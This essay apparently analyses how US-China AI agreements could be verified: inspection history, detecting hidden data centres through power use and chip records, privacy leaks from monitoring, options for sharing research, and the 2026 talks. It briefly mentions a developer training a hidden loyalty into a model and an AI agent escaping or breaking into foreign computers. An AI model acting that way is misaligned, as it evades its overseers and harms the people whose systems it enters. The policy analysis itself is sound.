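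The second failure was the reverse. Iraq had suspended its banned programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once other countries lifted their sanctions. When the United States invaded in 2003, Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction but had been unable to convince the American government of this.

Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam resisted inspections because they threatened his hold on power. They draw on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, who found no evidence for the common theory that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he still had the weapons, and a good deal against it. Throughout the 1990s the United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him. The CIA placed its own people in the inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with plotters. The inspectors also had good reason to visit the places where Saddam was most vulnerable.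 His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, and the office that had concealed the weapons programmes also protected him.

Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved such sites. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Their intelligence agencies had almost no direct evidence that the programmes continued, but they did not expect to find any, because Iraq had hidden weapons so well before. Soviet weapons scientists had misjudged the United States in the same way.

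Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war, which is probably too confident. Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002 and gave them wide access, and they had found no stockpiles when the invasion began four months later. By then the American government wanted Saddam gone for several reasons, and a few more months of inspections might not have changed its mind. The case is stronger evidence that an innocent government may refuse to prove its innocence when the inspectors' employers are trying to overthrow it.

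### Inspectors who can keep secrets

A neutral inspectorate could reduce the problem by telling the monitor only whether the builder was complying. But both sides would have to trust it, and Iraq had good reason to distrust the inspection teams that the CIA had infiltrated.

Inspectors also need tips about where to look, and these often come from governments' spies. Carnegie and Carson tested what encourages governments to share such intelligence with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. They found that after the agency got better at protecting secrets, its members gave it more intelligence and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

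Requiring an AI inspectorate to publish everything it receives could leave the public knowing less about hidden projects. An American or Chinese official with a photograph of a hidden data centre might withhold it to protect the person who took it. Publishing only verdicts would avoid this problem, unless a verdict revealed who had supplied the evidence.

### What a hidden data centre would reveal

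Training a leading AI model is easier to detect than a biological weapons laboratory because it takes thousands of specialised chips. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a large cluster of chips is an industrial installation that needs electricity, cooling and fast connections. Its owner must also buy advanced chips, whose supply chain is concentrated in a few places.

Some arithmetic shows how large a hidden site might have to be. California's law and New York's apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Suppose that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and uses 1.5 kilowatts including its share of the cooling, which is roughly right for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. The time and power needed to reach the threshold are then:

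| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 290 days | 15 megawatts |
| 40,000 | About 72 days | 60 megawatts |
| 100,000 | About 29 days | 150 megawatts |

Newer chips would do the work faster or with less power. A 15-megawatt cluster uses no more power than many ordinary factories, so a country could hide one inside an industrial site. A 150-megawatt site would need a substation and a lot of cooling equipment. Satellites can photograph both, and infrared sensors may pick up the waste heat even if the computers are underground. But these signs show only that a building uses a lot of electricity, so inspectors would still have to tell a secret AI project from a commercial data centre or a metal smelter. Mistaking one of those for a secret project would lead to a false accusation.

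Chip records would catch some sites that satellites missed, but only if the records were very accurate. If a country had two million advanced chips and inspectors could account for 98% of them, the missing 40,000 could cross the threshold in about ten weeks. Some of those chips would be broken or miscounted, so the gap would not prove that anyone was cheating.

The American government would also find it easier to count chips that American companies had sold. In November 2026 the H200 was the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, though he thought they were many years behind. If Chinese-made chips replace imported ones, the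 United States may no longer be able to track much of China's supply. Restrictions meant to preserve the American lead would then make an agreement harder to verify.

A government could cheat by splitting a training run between several sites or renting computing power abroad, which is why Daley says a real agreement would need help from other countries that host chips. The Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting advanced chips remotely that November. Those rules are export controls, but checking who rents the chips could also help verify an agreement.

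Speed also affects the chance of getting caught. If monitors had a 27% chance of noticing a hidden training run each month, a ten-month run would escape notice only about 4% of the time, while a one-month run would escape 73% of the time. The faster run would need ten times as many chips, though, which ought to make it easier to spot. Daley warns that detecting a forbidden run gives monitors no warning if somebody has already trained and copied the model.

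The number of operations used in training will also become a poorer guide to how dangerous a model is. Better algorithms can achieve the same ability with less computing, so a training run below the threshold may produce a model the agreement was meant to prevent. A model can also gain abilities without another training run if its owner lets it reason longer before it answers.

### Better monitoring can mean better spying

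Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, considers a modest agreement. The United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a set size, and a joint body would check the declarations against chip records. Neither side would have to stop training. In the assurance game, the declarations would lower the chance that a government races because it wrongly thinks its rival is racing.

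He assumes that both governments want this. A government would not want it if it expected even a small lead to give it a lasting monopoly, because a warning would help the other side catch up. In the model above, this case corresponds to a very large G.

Optimists expect technology to let governments check more while intruding less. Chips could sign tamper-proof records of how their owners used them, and cryptography could prove that a run was below the limit without revealing anything else. Daley accepts that such tools help, but argues that the software used to find a forbidden run can also infer other things from the same records. A series of reports on computing use may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a pattern of breakdowns may show how reliable a country's chips are. Even a narrow report may reveal when the next model is due if it is combined with satellite images,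 electricity use, job advertisements and supply-chain data. The monitor can also store the records and study them years later with better AI.

Daley describes a cycle that can begin when a government that fears spying gives inspectors less data. This leaves more doubt about whether the government is complying. Opponents of the agreement point to that doubt and demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. A better monitoring tool could therefore make agreement less likely.

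He takes the political part of this cycle from the talks on banning nuclear tests. Inspectors were needed because seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a scientific calculation. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspectors. American opponents of a full ban had stressed that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge cavity. This was physically possible, but nobody knew how practical it was. An opponent of an AI agreement could similarly treat every imaginable way of hiding chips as proof that verification is hopeless.

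Daley's main remedy, which he calls *filterability*, is a system that separates evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected government check what the inspectors collected and kept. That government would not have to rely only on inspectors' promises to ignore what they do not need. The missile sensor of the 1980s did something similar for a physical object. Daley cites recent work that reduces leakage in six small verification tasks, but admits that nobody has shown it can work against a hostile government. Even a perfect filter would not stop intelligence agencies from combining its output with what they know from other sources.

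He also proposes that companies, chip makers and independent scientists test monitoring systems together before negotiators take fixed positions. Scientists did this for two decades before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, though he thinks there will not be that much time for AI.

The cycle is plausible but has not been observed, since no country has yet inspected another's AI projects. Negotiators can also break it by replacing a visit with a better sensor, as they did in the 1987 missile treaty. Whether they could do so for AI depends on how much a government would lose if its rival learned other details of its projects. That loss may differ between a commercial data centre and one that also does military work.

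### Four options for sharing research

The AI 2040 plan takes a very different view of how much research needs to stay secret. It imagines a deal in which the United States and China slow AI development and check each other's data centres without relying on trust. It then compares four ways of handling the research itself:

| Option | Who can see the research | New models | Share of algorithms likely to leak |
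|---|---|---|---|
| *Total research transparency* | Almost everyone, almost immediately | Allowed | 67% |
| *Filtered transparency* | Researchers and auditors from both countries; the public may see edited reports | Allowed | 47% |
| *Algorithmic security* | Researchers and auditors who stay on the site and cannot send information out | Allowed | 14% |
| *Shutdown* | Nobody, because large-scale research stops | Banned | None, as there are no new algorithms |

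"Algorithms" here means the methods for building and training models. The percentages are very rough guesses by people who say they are not security experts. The leak is still large under filtered transparency because researchers go home at night and can remember what they have learned.

The first three options all keep models' weights secret. Total research transparency would do this by separating research data centres from the ones that serve customers. The research centres would release code, experiments and the models' written reasoning to anyone who asked, but would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte a second. A terabyte of weights could still leave in under 12 days, so the plan also calls for publishing a copy of all outgoing data so that outsiders could look for smuggled weights.

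The plan recommends total research transparency, which goes much further than the monitored access for 10,000 researchers that Kokotajlo proposed in 2025. It does so mainly because transparency would help governments regulate AI better. Governments would have to decide which abilities are too dangerous and whether to allow a new design. If the research were secret, the only experts with current knowledge would work for the companies that those decisions affected. If it were published, academics, rival companies and the public could find mistakes in a safety case, and courts and legislatures could judge whether a regulator was treating a company fairly.

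Publishing algorithms would also reduce the reward for racing to invent them, because competitors would get every improvement immediately. A company would therefore gain little from a design that made its models harder to monitor. Many more people could do safety research on the latest models. A developer would also find it harder to train a hidden loyalty to itself into a model, because every step of training would leave a public record.

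The claim most relevant to verification is that making companies' records public would help to catch cheating. A company disguising a forbidden run in a declared data centre might fool a few overworked auditors, but it could not predict what thousands of outsiders would look for in its records. Publication would not reveal an undeclared data centre, because its owner would publish nothing.

Hidden projects are also the main objection to the plan, because they could copy most of the published methods. They might then need fewer chips to build a dangerous model, which would make them harder to find. The plan acknowledges this risk but treats poor regulation as the greater danger. To reduce the risk, it would limit how many new algorithms the declared projects invent. The plan may be right if inspectors can account for nearly all the chips. Otherwise, algorithmic security looks better, although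 its auditors would have to judge the safety of the research with almost no outside help.

Total research transparency might also discourage safety work that could produce embarrassing results. The plan predicts objections from leading companies, which would dislike giving up their advantage, and from the American government, which would be reluctant to hand China its companies' methods.

Another danger is that the deal could collapse after the two countries had shared all their methods. They would then be more evenly matched than before, and each would know it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, two hostile rivals that know they are level take hardly any precautions. The plan therefore depends heavily on the limits lasting.

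The two governments could verify a deal under any of the four options, so verification does not require publishing the research to the world. The case for publishing it depends on whether governments would make good decisions without outside criticism.

### The US-China talks in 2026

Actual talks have not come close to any of these options. American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, where China complained about American restrictions on its AI industry, as 24 часа's *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева* reported. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that little more followed until May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue between their governments.

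US and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. At a summit in Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* quotes a Chinese statement that respects but does not adopt the American term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers.

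The September agreement on a US-China communication channel for AI incidents left out most of what would make the channel useful. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would count, or what each side would have to tell the other.

Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* had modest expectations for the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought it would likely be used if an AI agent broke into computers in the other country. He said both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal rule, and California's law probably would not cover a break-in that hurt nobody. An American official could therefore promise in good faith to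 warn China about an escaped agent and never learn that one had escaped. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said cooperation was harder because the United States was ahead but China was close enough to believe it could catch up.

Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the next round of the dialogue would take place by November. Shortly before Trump travelled to Shenzhen that month, Bessent said the two countries would use the dialogue there to share testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). As of early December, there was no public report that the round had taken place.

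Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to work together against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent announced the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself.

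The US-China promise to keep humans in control of military AI is about conduct, and it would be unusually hard to check. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the promise does not appear in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they have yet to decide which operations count as major. A drone that waits for a person's approval looks the same from outside as one that does not, and a programmer could remove the need for approval. Inspectors would have to examine the software of weapons in service, which both armies would be very reluctant to show a rival. The promise may still be worth having if both governments are afraid of starting a war by mistake, since each would then have its own reason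 to keep it.

Trump also said at the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. He and Xi expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
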